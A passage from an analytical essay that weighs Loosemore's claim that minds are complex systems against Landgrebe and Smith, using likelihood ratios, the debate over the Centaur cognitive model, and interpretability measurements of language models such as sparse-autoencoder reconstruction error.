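Loosemore largely agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about the brain, but they give nearly opposite advice. Loosemore recommended staying close to human cognition, while Landgrebe and Smith hold that this is the only possible approach and that it cannot work.

Loosemore differs from Landgrebe and Smith mainly over the prediction premise. He wanted researchers to build many systems and measure how they perform, so that nobody would have to predict a mind's behaviour from its parts. Landgrebe and Smith think engineers can meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the result. But in their reply to critics they also said that tests of a machine need not be mathematical, and that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres, yet people still design good tyres. If testing can make up for a missing model of tyres,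 Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why it could never do so for a mind.

The two sides also have different burdens of proof. Loosemore needs a good argument that complexity would defeat the usual methods, and some reason to think the chance of complexity is large enough to matter. A funder who puts that chance at 10% might sensibly pay for a few unusual projects. Landgrebe and Smith need every premise to be true. If someone is 90% sure of each of the four premises other than the definition, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. That would be a serious reason to doubt that AGI is coming, but a poor basis for "not ever". To be 99% sure of all four together, they would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

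Loosemore's position is easier to defend partly because it commits him to less. A machine with human-level intelligence would refute Landgrebe and Smith no matter how it was built. It would not by itself refute Loosemore, who always said that AGI was possible. He would expect its builders to have used an unusual method. If they had used the usual one, he could say that intelligence had turned out not to be complex, and his conditional would still stand. To refute the conditional, a critic would have to show both that the machine was complex in Loosemore's sense and that its builders had designed it in the usual way.

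## When does a model become evidence about the human mind?

Loosemore's warning matters to engineers only if real minds have a fair chance of being complex systems, and describing an invented mind cannot show that they do. A working model might show this if it led researchers to discover something new about people. The strength of this evidence would depend on how likely the discovery would have been if the human mind worked differently.

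### The likelihood ratio

Let *H* be the hypothesis that human minds are CB systems, and suppose a reader gives it a probability of 0.1. The reader then learns some fact, *E*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of *E* if *H* is true, divided by the probability of *E* if *H* is false:

likelihood ratio = *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)

By Bayes's rule, the new odds on *H* are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

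First, let *E* be the fact that someone can describe a CB system. Loosemore could describe one because he knew complex systems research and had a good imagination, which would be true whether or not units were fighting inside his head. A person with a CB mind might conceivably get the idea by noticing the units, but in Loosemore's story an observer sees little of the fighting. The description is about equally likely whether or not *H* is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability of *H* stays at 0.1.

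Now suppose an engineer builds a CB network and finds that it makes an odd kind of mistake that nobody has ever looked for in people. Psychologists look, and people make it too. Suppose the probability of this result was 0.6 if *H* is true and 0.1 if *H* is false. The first figure is below 1 because the network is only one of many possible CB systems, and the human one might make different mistakes. The ratio is 6, so the odds of *H* go from 1:9 to 6:9, and its probability rises to 0.4.

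The same calculation in whole numbers starts with 1,000 equally likely cases. *H* is true in 100 of them, and people show the mistake in 60 of those. *H* is false in the other 900, and people show the mistake in 90 of those. People therefore show the mistake in 150 cases, and *H* is true in 60 of those 150, or 40%.

The search could support the engineer's case for *H* only because it could also have weakened it. If the psychologists had found nothing, 40 cases would remain in which *H* is true and 810 in which it is false, so the probability of *H* would fall to about 0.047.

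The hardest of these figures to estimate is the probability of the mistake if people are not CB systems, because it has to cover every other account of the mind. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of *H* would rise only to about 0.18. One important rival possibility is that the mind works by competition between units, but keeps the competition going with mechanisms that any engineer could understand. If such a mind would make the same mistake, then finding the mistake in people supports competition in general but not the obscure mechanisms, which are the part of *H* that Loosemore's argument depends on.

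### What a proof of coherence can add

A design can raise *H* without any data about people if the reader had doubted that the design made sense. Let *C* be the statement that CB systems are coherent, meaning that nothing in the idea of one contradicts anything else in it. Human minds cannot be CB systems unless CB systems are coherent, so *H* implies *C*. For a reader who learns that *C* is true, the new probability of *H* is therefore

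*P*(*H* | *C*) = *P*(*H*) / *P*(*C*)

If the reader had given *C* a probability of 0.5, the probability of *H* doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The reader discards the 500 of the 1,000 cases in which CB systems are incoherent. *H* was false in all of those, so it is true in 100 of the remaining 500.

Once the reader is sure of *C*, its probability is 1, and dividing by 1 changes nothing, so a second proof of coherence or a richer description of the units can't raise *H* any further. The gain from the first proof also depends on how much the reader doubted *C*. Someone who already gave *C* a probability of 0.9 would raise *H* only to about 0.11. Most of Loosemore's readers were probably closer to this case, since few people would suspect that a population of competing units is self-contradictory.

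Even the small gain requires a proof. Loosemore's description does not provide one because it lacks rules for the units, but a running program would.

The formula applies to anything else that *H* requires. Suppose the reader who has reached 0.2 thinks there is an even chance that evolution could have produced CB systems from early nervous systems. Learning that it could would raise the probability of *H* to 0.4. But nobody can learn this from the story, and once the doubt about evolution is gone, it can't raise the probability again. A tidy mind also has to be coherent and within evolution's reach, so a reader who doubted this would have to raise the probability of a tidy mind by the same rule when those doubts went away.

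### From similar behaviour to a shared mechanism

Researchers who build models of the mind seldom calculate likelihood ratios. More often, they report that a model behaves as people do and draw a conclusion about how people work. Guest and Martin examined this step in studies that compare artificial neural networks with brains. In Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, the argument looks like this when written out in full:

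1. If a model correlates with data on human behaviour or brain activity, then the model does what people do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, this model does what people do.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes the first one about anything as complex as a brain. Researchers' conduct suggests this too, since they rely on the premise when a model succeeds but not when it fails. If the premise were true, a model that does not do what people do could not correlate with the human data. Yet many image-recognition networks match people well on ordinary photographs and fail on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to mislead them. A network may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon although no person can see that anything has changed. Researchers usually respond by saying that the network needs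 better training or an extra component, rather than concluding that it was never like a person.

A model's correlation with human data doesn't show that it works the way people do. Researchers reasonably believe the reverse, that a model that works the way people do will correlate with the data. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have come past.

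The mistake matters so much in the study of minds because of multiple realisability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Someone who opens the clockwork one and finds that it needs winding would be wrong to conclude that the other does too. People can look inside both clocks and check, but nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms in comparable detail, and finding them is the purpose of the research.

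"The model behaves like people, so people work like the model" is invalid as a deduction, but a match can still be evidence. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation, which scientists use all the time, has the same logical form. For example, a wet street is good evidence of rain in a village with no street-cleaning lorry. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the match is if people share the model's mechanism than if they don't. If few other mechanisms would have produced the match, the ratio is large. If a shared mechanism would have guaranteed the match, but the modeller could have obtained it 95% of the time whatever mechanism people use, the ratio is only about 1.05, and the probability of a hypothesis that started at 10% rises to about 10.5%.

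### What Centaur can predict

Since 2024, psychologists have been arguing over Centaur, a language model that matches people unusually well. Its builders took a finished language model and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The team rewrote every experiment as plain text, with the instructions first and then each thing the participant saw and did. For one experiment, the text contains instructions to choose between two slot machines, followed by the keys the participant pressed and the points they received.

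The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model with about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. They kept these fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones, then trained the new ones for about five days so that the model gave higher probability to the choices people had made.

For the main test, the team held back a tenth of the participants and measured how well Centaur predicted each of their choices, given everything the participant had done so far. The measure was negative log-likelihood. If a model assigns probability *p* to the choice the person makes, its score for that choice is −ln *p*. The final score is the average over all choices, so lower is better. The team also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data.

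| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, as a geometric average. The specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, averaged about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. In the three-option task, however, the specialised model performed close to chance, which scores about 1.10, so beating it was no great achievement.

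The team also tested whether the model resembled the brain. They used brain scans of 94 people doing the planning task, and tried to predict the activity of each brain region from the numbers inside the model. Centaur's numbers predicted it better than Llama's, although neither model had been trained on brain data.

The claims made for Centaur have varied. In their preprint, *Centaur* (2024), Binz and colleagues called it a foundation model of human cognition and introduced it right after lamenting that psychology had no single model of the whole mind. Helmholtz Munich, the research centre where Binz works, announced it as AI that thinks like us. The published article more cautiously presents a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and leaves turning the model into a theory to future research.

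### Where Centaur and people part company

In their published article, Centaur's builders recalled an old fear that researchers in established fields would attack any unified model like "killer bees". Criticism of Centaur came quickly. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praised the dataset but argued that the team had not put the model through severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it.

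The critics' complaint about limits is the easiest to check. One task in Psych-101 is digit span, in which people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it. Most adults start to fail at around seven digits. Centaur predicted people's accuracy in this task better than the specialised model did. But Bowers (2025) reported in a series of posts that when the critics gave Centaur longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It could also answer a reaction-time task accurately in one millisecond when asked to, which no person can do.

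These requests lie far outside anything in the training data, as a defender could point out, but a person who has never seen a 256-digit list also fails to recall it, because human short-term memory runs out. If Centaur had predicted people's scores through a similar limit, that limit should have shown up in the longer lists as well. Its good fit to the digit-span data therefore came from something else, presumably regularities in how often people fail at each length. This is an example of multiple realisability, in which two different mechanisms produce similar scores, and the longer lists reveal the difference between them.

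*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found a different weakness. Predicting a person's next choice from all the earlier ones is much easier than producing a whole series of choices unaided. If someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, a little after the better machine becomes the worse one, the rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But when the same rule is used to generate the whole series, it never switches, so it misses the person's response to the change, which is what the experiment was about.

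Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself in a task like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after trial 50. Centaur had predicted choices in the task better than plain Llama, but when it played, it adapted more weakly than a standard learning model, and in some runs it never adapted at all. Because the comparison was not with human players, it tests likeness to people only indirectly. The team did use human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on that test, made far more errors than people do.

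On a third task, the two teams disagree. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. They explore more when they have six choices left, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that when Centaur played this game, it earned about as much as people did, 54.12 points on average against 52.78, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of remaining choices, which the task was designed to measure. Average earnings are a weak test, because quite different strategies can earn the same amount. The similar level of exploration is stronger evidence that Centaur behaves like people, and the two results may differ because the teams measured exploration differently.

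### Prediction without a mechanism

Even a model that passed all these tests could leave the mind unexplained. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argued in *Not Even Wrong* that theories of cognition consist of mechanisms, and that Centaur does not propose any. Any serious theory of memory also rules out certain patterns, such as memories that become easier to recall the longer you leave them, or long lists that are easier to remember than short ones. Orr and colleagues expect that a model like Centaur would reproduce these patterns just as well as real ones if somebody trained it on them.

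Centaur's success at predicting people did not confirm any theory of the mind, because its failure would not have refuted one. If it had predicted people no better than chance, the fault could have lain in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's general design or any of its 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about how people think.

This is the strongest of the objections, though Orr and colleagues support it with one misleading figure. They calculate that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which suggests that it could have memorised the answers. But Centaur's team adjusted only the small set of added parameters, about ten per choice, and tested the model on people whose choices it had never seen. Centaur did learn something general about how people behave in experiments. The dispute is about whether what it learned resembles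 the mental processes behind that behaviour.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to answer this by experiment. They gave five general-purpose language models, none fine-tuned on Psych-101, documents about the structure of the planning task. The models came close to Centaur's fit, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the fine-tuning also matched the brain recordings well. If these results hold, a close fit and a match to brain recordings are about as likely whether or not a model was trained specifically on human choices, so neither is good evidence that the model and the mind share a mechanism.

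The result is suggestive, but it comes from one task and a sequence of only 300 human decisions, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The team also had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, at a setting that is supposed to make it give the same answer every time.

Da Pelo and colleagues describe an error they call the ascription fallacy, in which researchers see a machine perform as well as people do and then explain the machine with the theory that explains people. To guard against it, they propose a score for cognitive plausibility that runs from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on how many of the mechanisms in a chosen theory of cognition the model contains. The other half depends equally on the range of tasks the model can do and on how closely its accuracy, errors and timing match people's. By their formula, a model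 with none of the theory's mechanisms could score at most about 0.5, even if it could do every task people can and matched their accuracy, errors and timing exactly.

Such a score expresses the critics' view in numbers but does not support it, because the critics chose the weights. The score also depends on the chosen theory being correct. If people do not think as the theory describes, a model that worked exactly as people do would get a lower score for doing so.

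The brain recordings raise a similar difficulty. To relate Centaur's internal numbers to the scans, Binz and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each person and each brain region. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur and the participant both have to keep track of the same details of the task, such as which option someone chose and whether it brought a reward. Any system that tracks these details, and even a written record of the experiment, will contain some information that helps to predict activity in a brain doing the same task.

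### What Centaur's builders have replied

Centaur's builders have not published a point-by-point answer to these critics. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later argued that the model's basic limitation lies in understanding instructions. Live Science asked the builders about that critique, but they had not responded by the time its article appeared. Binz had invited outside tests from the start, telling Ryan Whalen of *The Debrief* that the research community needed to validate the model, and his team made it freely available for that purpose.

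The Centaur team's best answer to the criticism that prediction explains nothing was already in their original article. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how participants behaved in an experiment where people chose between two products based on several experts' ratings. According to its description, participants chose the product with more good ratings and, if there was a tie, followed the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained some pattern that the rule missed.

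The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7. The new model is as accurate as Centaur and easy to understand. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers find the choices their rule had missed, but did not explain why people made them.

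Some of the same people later took this much further in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). The team includes three of Centaur's builders, and Younes Strittmatter had also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. They accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that a simulator can help people find good theories without being right about everything, as long as it is right about whatever distinguishes the theories under consideration.

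They tested this with an automated system. In each round, a language model designs experiments for which two theories predict different results, Centaur simulates the participants, and the system rewrites whichever theory does worse. They started it with two well-known rules for choosing between products. In Take-The-Best, a person goes by the most reliable cue on which the products differ and ignores the rest. In Tallying, a person counts how many cues favour each product. After 25 rounds, the system had produced two new theories without using any human participants. In the better one, people go through the cues in order of reliability and stop if the products differ enough on one of them. If no difference is large enough, they weigh all the cues together.

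The team then compared the theories with ten experiments on real people. The better new theory predicted the proportion of people choosing a given product with a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for Take-The-Best and about 40 for Tallying. Theories that the same system had developed from those ten experiments did only slightly better, at about 13.

This is a good answer to the complaint that Centaur cannot contribute to theory, but only within limits that the team mostly acknowledges. The task was close to ones in Centaur's training data, and each choice was independent of the others, so the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues found could not affect the result. The comparison also does not show how much Centaur contributed. The language model that wrote the theories had presumably read a lot of psychology, and might have improved on two such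 simple rules even with a cruder simulator.

The reply also changes Centaur's role to a source of hypotheses, while the evidence comes from the people in the ten experiments. This role is more modest than being a model of the mind, and much easier to defend. Jagadish and colleagues recommend moving to human participants once the remaining theories make similar predictions.

### Four conditions

Before a model like Centaur or a future CB network could count as evidence about the mind itself, the modeller has to say which parts of the model stand for something in people, what they stand for, and which parts are only there to make the program run. Guest and Martin ask modellers to name the properties that are supposed to be mechanisms, and warn that the answer can easily be empty. For example, a deep neural network and a brain both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but that explains nothing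 in particular because it describes everything a brain does.

Psych-101 shows how a mapping between model and mind can be missing. In one experiment, people saw coloured shapes and pressed a key as fast as they could. Centaur's version is a text in which a participant sees "colour2" and presses X "in 381.0ms". When Centaur produces such a number, it is predicting the next piece of text, and the number does not correspond to the duration of any process inside it. Orr and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether people would behave the same way if given the text version. To provide a mapping for a CB network, the builder would have to say what in the brain counts as a unit and how an experimenter could tell that one was asleep.

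The model also has to make risky predictions, which follow from the mapped parts and would probably fail if people worked differently. Centaur passed risky tests of its ability to predict behaviour in new experiments. These did not test any claim about mechanisms, because the team had not made one. The builder of a CB network would have to finish it before looking at the human errors it is supposed to predict. If the builder keeps adjusting the network until it makes the same mistakes as people, a match is likely whether or not people are CB systems, and the ratio of 6 shrinks towards 1.

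Researchers estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio by comparing a model with its rivals. The comparison has to be fair. As Namazova and colleagues note, psychologists normally fit a specialised model to each participant separately, and the method used for Centaur put such models at a disadvantage by testing them on people they had not been fitted to. Orr and colleagues complain that the comparison left out programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which psychologists have developed over decades as general accounts of cognition. The most important rival to a CB network is the same network with its obscure mechanisms removed and the rest retrained with equal care. If that version still made the human mistakes, the mistakes would be no evidence for Loosemore's hypothesis over a tidier one.

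The last requirement is to change something on purpose and see whether the model and people change in the same way. Watching two clocks keep time for an hour doesn't show what drives them, but if both are left unwound for a month, the clockwork one will stop. The 256-digit list was this kind of test, because Centaur and people had seemed alike until somebody made the list longer.

Intervening on the mechanism itself is better still. Suppose a CB network has an obscure mechanism that seems to do nothing, and the builder's mapping links it to a particular circuit in the brain. Without the mechanism, the network can still name objects but can't combine two ideas into a new one. Researchers could then test people with stroke damage to that circuit, or briefly disrupt it in volunteers with a magnetic pulse. If those people could still name a chair and a boat but could no longer imagine a chair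 that floats, the link between that circuit and that loss would be hard to explain with other accounts of the mind. If they could combine ideas as well as before, the builder would have to give up the mapping or the mechanism.

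## What does the later record of AI say about the complexity claim?

Loosemore had no data about people to support the CB story, but he appealed to fifty years of failure in his own field. How much that history supports him depends on how likely the same failures would have been if the complex systems problem did not exist.

### Fifty years of failure

The failures were also very likely if computing power and data were too scarce. A program that plans by trying every sequence of actions, with ten possible actions at each step, has a million six-step plans to check. A computer that checks a million plans a second would finish in one second, but it would need nearly 12 days for twelve-step plans and more than 30,000 years for eighteen-step plans. The program's builders would see it do well on small problems and become too slow on larger ones, and they would give up. This is the pattern Loosemore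 described, even though every part of the program is easy to understand.

Programs that learn also lacked computing power. Training a neural network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A language model with 67 million parameters is tiny by today's standards, but training it on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A good workstation in 1990 could do perhaps ten million operations a second, so the training would have taken nearly 1,300 years. A desktop computer in 2008 was about a thousand times faster and would have taken about fifteen months.

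In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers were far too weak for human-level intelligence, so people did not invent the shortage of computing power afterwards as an excuse. He expected personal computers to match the brain's computing power in about forty years.

Suppose a reader in 2008 gave the complex systems problem a 20% chance of being real and thought that, if real, it would have made failure certain. If it was not real, the reader thought scarcity would still have stopped everyone with 90% probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the record of failure raises the 20% only to about 22%.

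AI failed many times, but the failures were not independent, because every project had to use the computers of its day. If scarcity was enough to stop one project, it was probably enough to stop them all, so the chance that ten projects would all fail without any complex systems problem is still at least 90%. The combined ratio therefore stays at 1.11 or below, however many failures there were. Ten independent failures with a ratio of 1.11 each would have given a combined ratio of about 2.9.

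A project that failed despite ample computing power and data would have been much better evidence for Loosemore, but such projects were hard to find in 2008. If scarcity explains the earlier failures, familiar methods should start to work once computers are fast enough, which his thesis does not predict. The years since 2008 therefore test his thesis better than the fifty years before.

### What AI systems do now

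Large language models now hold conversations, reason through problems in several steps, write and run computer code, and search the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, describes systems that combine a trained model with a harness, which is ordinary code that controls when the model runs, what input it receives and which tools are used. The harness has the model repeatedly reason, act and observe the result until the task is complete, without a person guiding each step. Many of these systems handle images and spreadsheets as well as text. The book covers assistants for medicine, trading, programming and scientific research, and lists memory, hallucination and explainability among the limitations.

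People still dispute whether any such system amounts to an AGI, so the claim that the usual methods can never produce one remains open. But Loosemore's complaint that researchers mollycoddle their programs is now much weaker. A language model forms its own internal representations from text instead of being given a list of meanings, and people use it for tasks its developers never listed. However, it has not had to manage by itself for a lifetime, which was also part of his test.

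### Success as evidence against the thesis

Language models get most of their abilities from a fairly simple training recipe. Engineers set up a network with a very large number of parameters and have it assign a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, as in Centaur's scores. The computer then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves that parameter slightly in the helpful direction:

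*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ*<sub>old</sub> − *η*∇*L*(*θ*<sub>old</sub>)

Here *θ* is the list of parameters, *L* is the average loss on some text, ∇*L* lists how fast *L* changes with each parameter, and *η* is a small step size. The computer repeats this step many times. Developers usually add further training that rewards good answers.

Training searches a space far too large to check one possibility at a time, yet it finishes in weeks or months. Small changes in the parameters can gradually improve the predictions, as in the easy version of the search through 100 yes-or-no choices. This counts against Loosemore's claim that no short path of improvements leads from the engineer's starting point to a working system, at least for the abilities that language models have.

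Researchers also arrived at these models by what looks like the method he expected to fail, starting with a narrow design and generalising it, and in this case it worked very well. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Other researchers extended it to all kinds of text, and later to images and code, largely by making the networks bigger and training them on more data.

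### Trained networks as the product of experiment

A defender of Loosemore can read the same history differently. Engineers write the training recipe, but they do not choose the final parameter values, and nobody can tell from the recipe which mechanisms a network will acquire. A trained network is therefore very unlike a cleaned-up version. Its mechanisms come from a search, as they did in the CB story, and may be just as tangled.

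Loosemore recommended something similar in *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, where he asked researchers to build "generators", systems with adjustable parameters that can produce large sets of models. A network design does this in a way, because each setting of its parameters is a different model. His framework was a generalised form of connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, as connectionism's new wave. Loosemore was therefore closer to the methods that succeeded than his attack on mainstream AI suggests.

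Some researchers also describe their work on language models in terms that fit his view. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer contrast older engineering, in which people stacked one building block on another, with current work, in which they look for behaviours that emerge from a finished model. They call the newer work "arguably already a complex systems science". This describes how researchers now have to study the models, but it does not establish that nobody could ever derive a model's behaviour from its parts.

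The defence has two weaknesses. Loosemore wanted researchers to learn about mechanisms from experiments, but a training run can produce an excellent model without showing its builders why it works. The defence also came after the success it explains. If large trained networks had failed, he could have added them to the list of abandoned approaches. Their success would support his thesis only if the thesis had made it more likely beforehand than rival views did, and the scarcity explanation predicted it at least as clearly.

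Agentic systems also include a harness that people designed by deciding what it should do and writing the code. A defender of the complexity claim has to accept that tidy parts can work well when joined to an untidy one.

### A prediction that would separate the two readings

On both readings, trained networks are useful. The readings differ on whether anyone could replace what is inside the networks with something tidier. Researchers could test this by building a version of a trained network from only the parts they understand.

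If success counts against Loosemore, the tidy version should get steadily closer to the original as researchers understand more of it, and an engineer who knows what a missing part does should be able to write a working substitute. If the networks are what Loosemore feared, a small remainder should stay hard to explain, and leaving it out should do far more damage than leaving out understood parts of the same total size. Retraining the tidy version should not close the gap, and knowing what the remainder does should not help anyone replace it.

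Somebody would have to set the amounts in advance, because otherwise either side could claim almost any result as support. For example, a supporter of Loosemore could predict that leaving out the last 1% of a network's activity will halve its score on some reasoning test, even after retraining.

Even a perfectly tidy reconstruction would not fully settle the complexity claim, because Loosemore's argument was about designers, who start without a working example. Someone who understands every wheel of a watch after taking it apart could not necessarily have invented it.

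### How much of a language model can people account for?

Researchers in interpretability, who try to find out what happens inside trained networks, have carried out part of this test. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or latent, corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. One common type works like this:

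*z* = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*

The first line scores every latent for how well it fits the activations *x*, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line adds the chosen entries together, weighted by their scores, to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training sets the matrices *W* and the list of numbers *b*. Researchers can then replace *x* with *x̂*, run the rest of the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring Loosemore's "99% understandable" mind.

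Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at one layer of GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million latents. The reconstruction preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on a common measure, but the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The two figures describe the same result. The common measure compares the reconstruction with what happens when researchers replace all the activations with zeros:

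recovered = 1 − (*L*<sub>reconstructed</sub> − *L*<sub>original</sub>) / (*L*<sub>zeros</sub> − *L*<sub>original</sub>)

Suppose the loss is 2.00 originally, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction adds 0.18 to the loss, compared with 10 for zeros, so it scores 98.2%. Zeros damage the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeros also exaggerate the damage by pushing a network into states it never normally enters. The paper's experiments therefore use average activations as the baseline. The computing-power measure is more demanding because, late in training, it takes a lot of computing power to reduce the loss slightly.

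Loosemore's story has the same ambiguity. A mind might be 99% understandable by one count and much less so by another, and he did not say what he was counting. But he did say that intelligence would drop like a stone without the remaining 1%. Falling back to a tenth of the computing power is a serious loss, but the weaker language model still works.

A good reconstruction also does not mean that anyone understands the model. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited entries could reconstruct everything perfectly, using one entry at a time, and still reveal no structure. Even a plausible label may be wrong. They describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score, although it covers far too many cases.

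More recently, researchers have trained systems to describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in ordinary sentences. A second component then tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), such descriptions captured about 75% of the variance, a measure of how much the activations differ from one another. As the reconstructions became more accurate during training, the descriptions became more useful but also contained more made-up claims. The correlation between reconstruction accuracy and made-up claims ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across three models.

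### The unexplained remainder

The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder misses more closely resembles Loosemore's last 1%. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell as they enlarged the dictionary, but the curve that best fit their results levels off above zero. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in three language models. They tried to predict each error, *x* − *x̂*, from a weighted sum of the original activations. This linear rule predicted about half of the error, though the share varied widely between autoencoders. They called the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of latents active at once stayed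 the same. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error gave worse reconstructions and features that were harder to interpret.

So far this fits Loosemore's picture of an odd ingredient that resists explanation. But the nonlinear part harmed the model's predictions only in proportion to its size, much like the rest of the error, whereas the tiny ingredient in the CB story matters enormously.

An earlier result had seemed more favorable to him. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee replaced activations with autoencoder reconstructions and found that this did more damage than random changes of the same size. The extra damage disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, used random changes that moved activations in the direction of the difference between two real ones. The first comparison had apparently used changes to which the model was unusually insensitive,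 so it didn't show that the part the autoencoders failed to reconstruct was especially important.

Engels and colleagues could also reduce the nonlinear error somewhat by using the latents of earlier layers, so some of what looked inexplicable at one layer was related to things researchers had already identified in earlier ones. This is some evidence against "no relationship at all", although much of the error remained.

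### Newer measurements

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used one dictionary for four models. The reconstructions left about a third to a half of the variance unexplained, but raised the loss by only 0.04 to 0.15, which lowers the average probability of the correct token by 4% to 14%. Qwen's reconstruction left 53% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by only 0.05, while Llama's left 32% unexplained and raised it by 0.15. The amount of unexplained variance is evidently a poor guide to its importance across models.

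*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that its reconstruction predicted text better than the original activations did, with a loss about 0.2 lower. The paper describes this effect as new to the field, so it needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, tidying may have removed some noise, as in the opposite ending to Loosemore's story. But an autoencoder is itself a trained network, so it may have added useful information.

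Most of these tests change one layer at a time, but Loosemore was worried about whole systems. Thirty replacements that each add 0.05 to the loss would add 1.5 in total if their effects summed, and more if they made one another worse. *ReSAE* (2026) proposes a measure called overinteraction, which compares the damage from replacing several layers together with the sum of the damage from replacing each one separately. A large positive value would be a sign of the interdependence Loosemore had in mind.

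In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart most of a small language model at once. They divided its 24 main parameter matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. Another network estimated which pieces mattered for each token, picking out an average of 205, or about 2%. The team then tested how well the model worked with different sets of pieces.

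| What the model could use | Loss | Training compute for equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the small remainder they failed to capture | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important pieces, with the others turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above one half | 3.02 | 8.0% |

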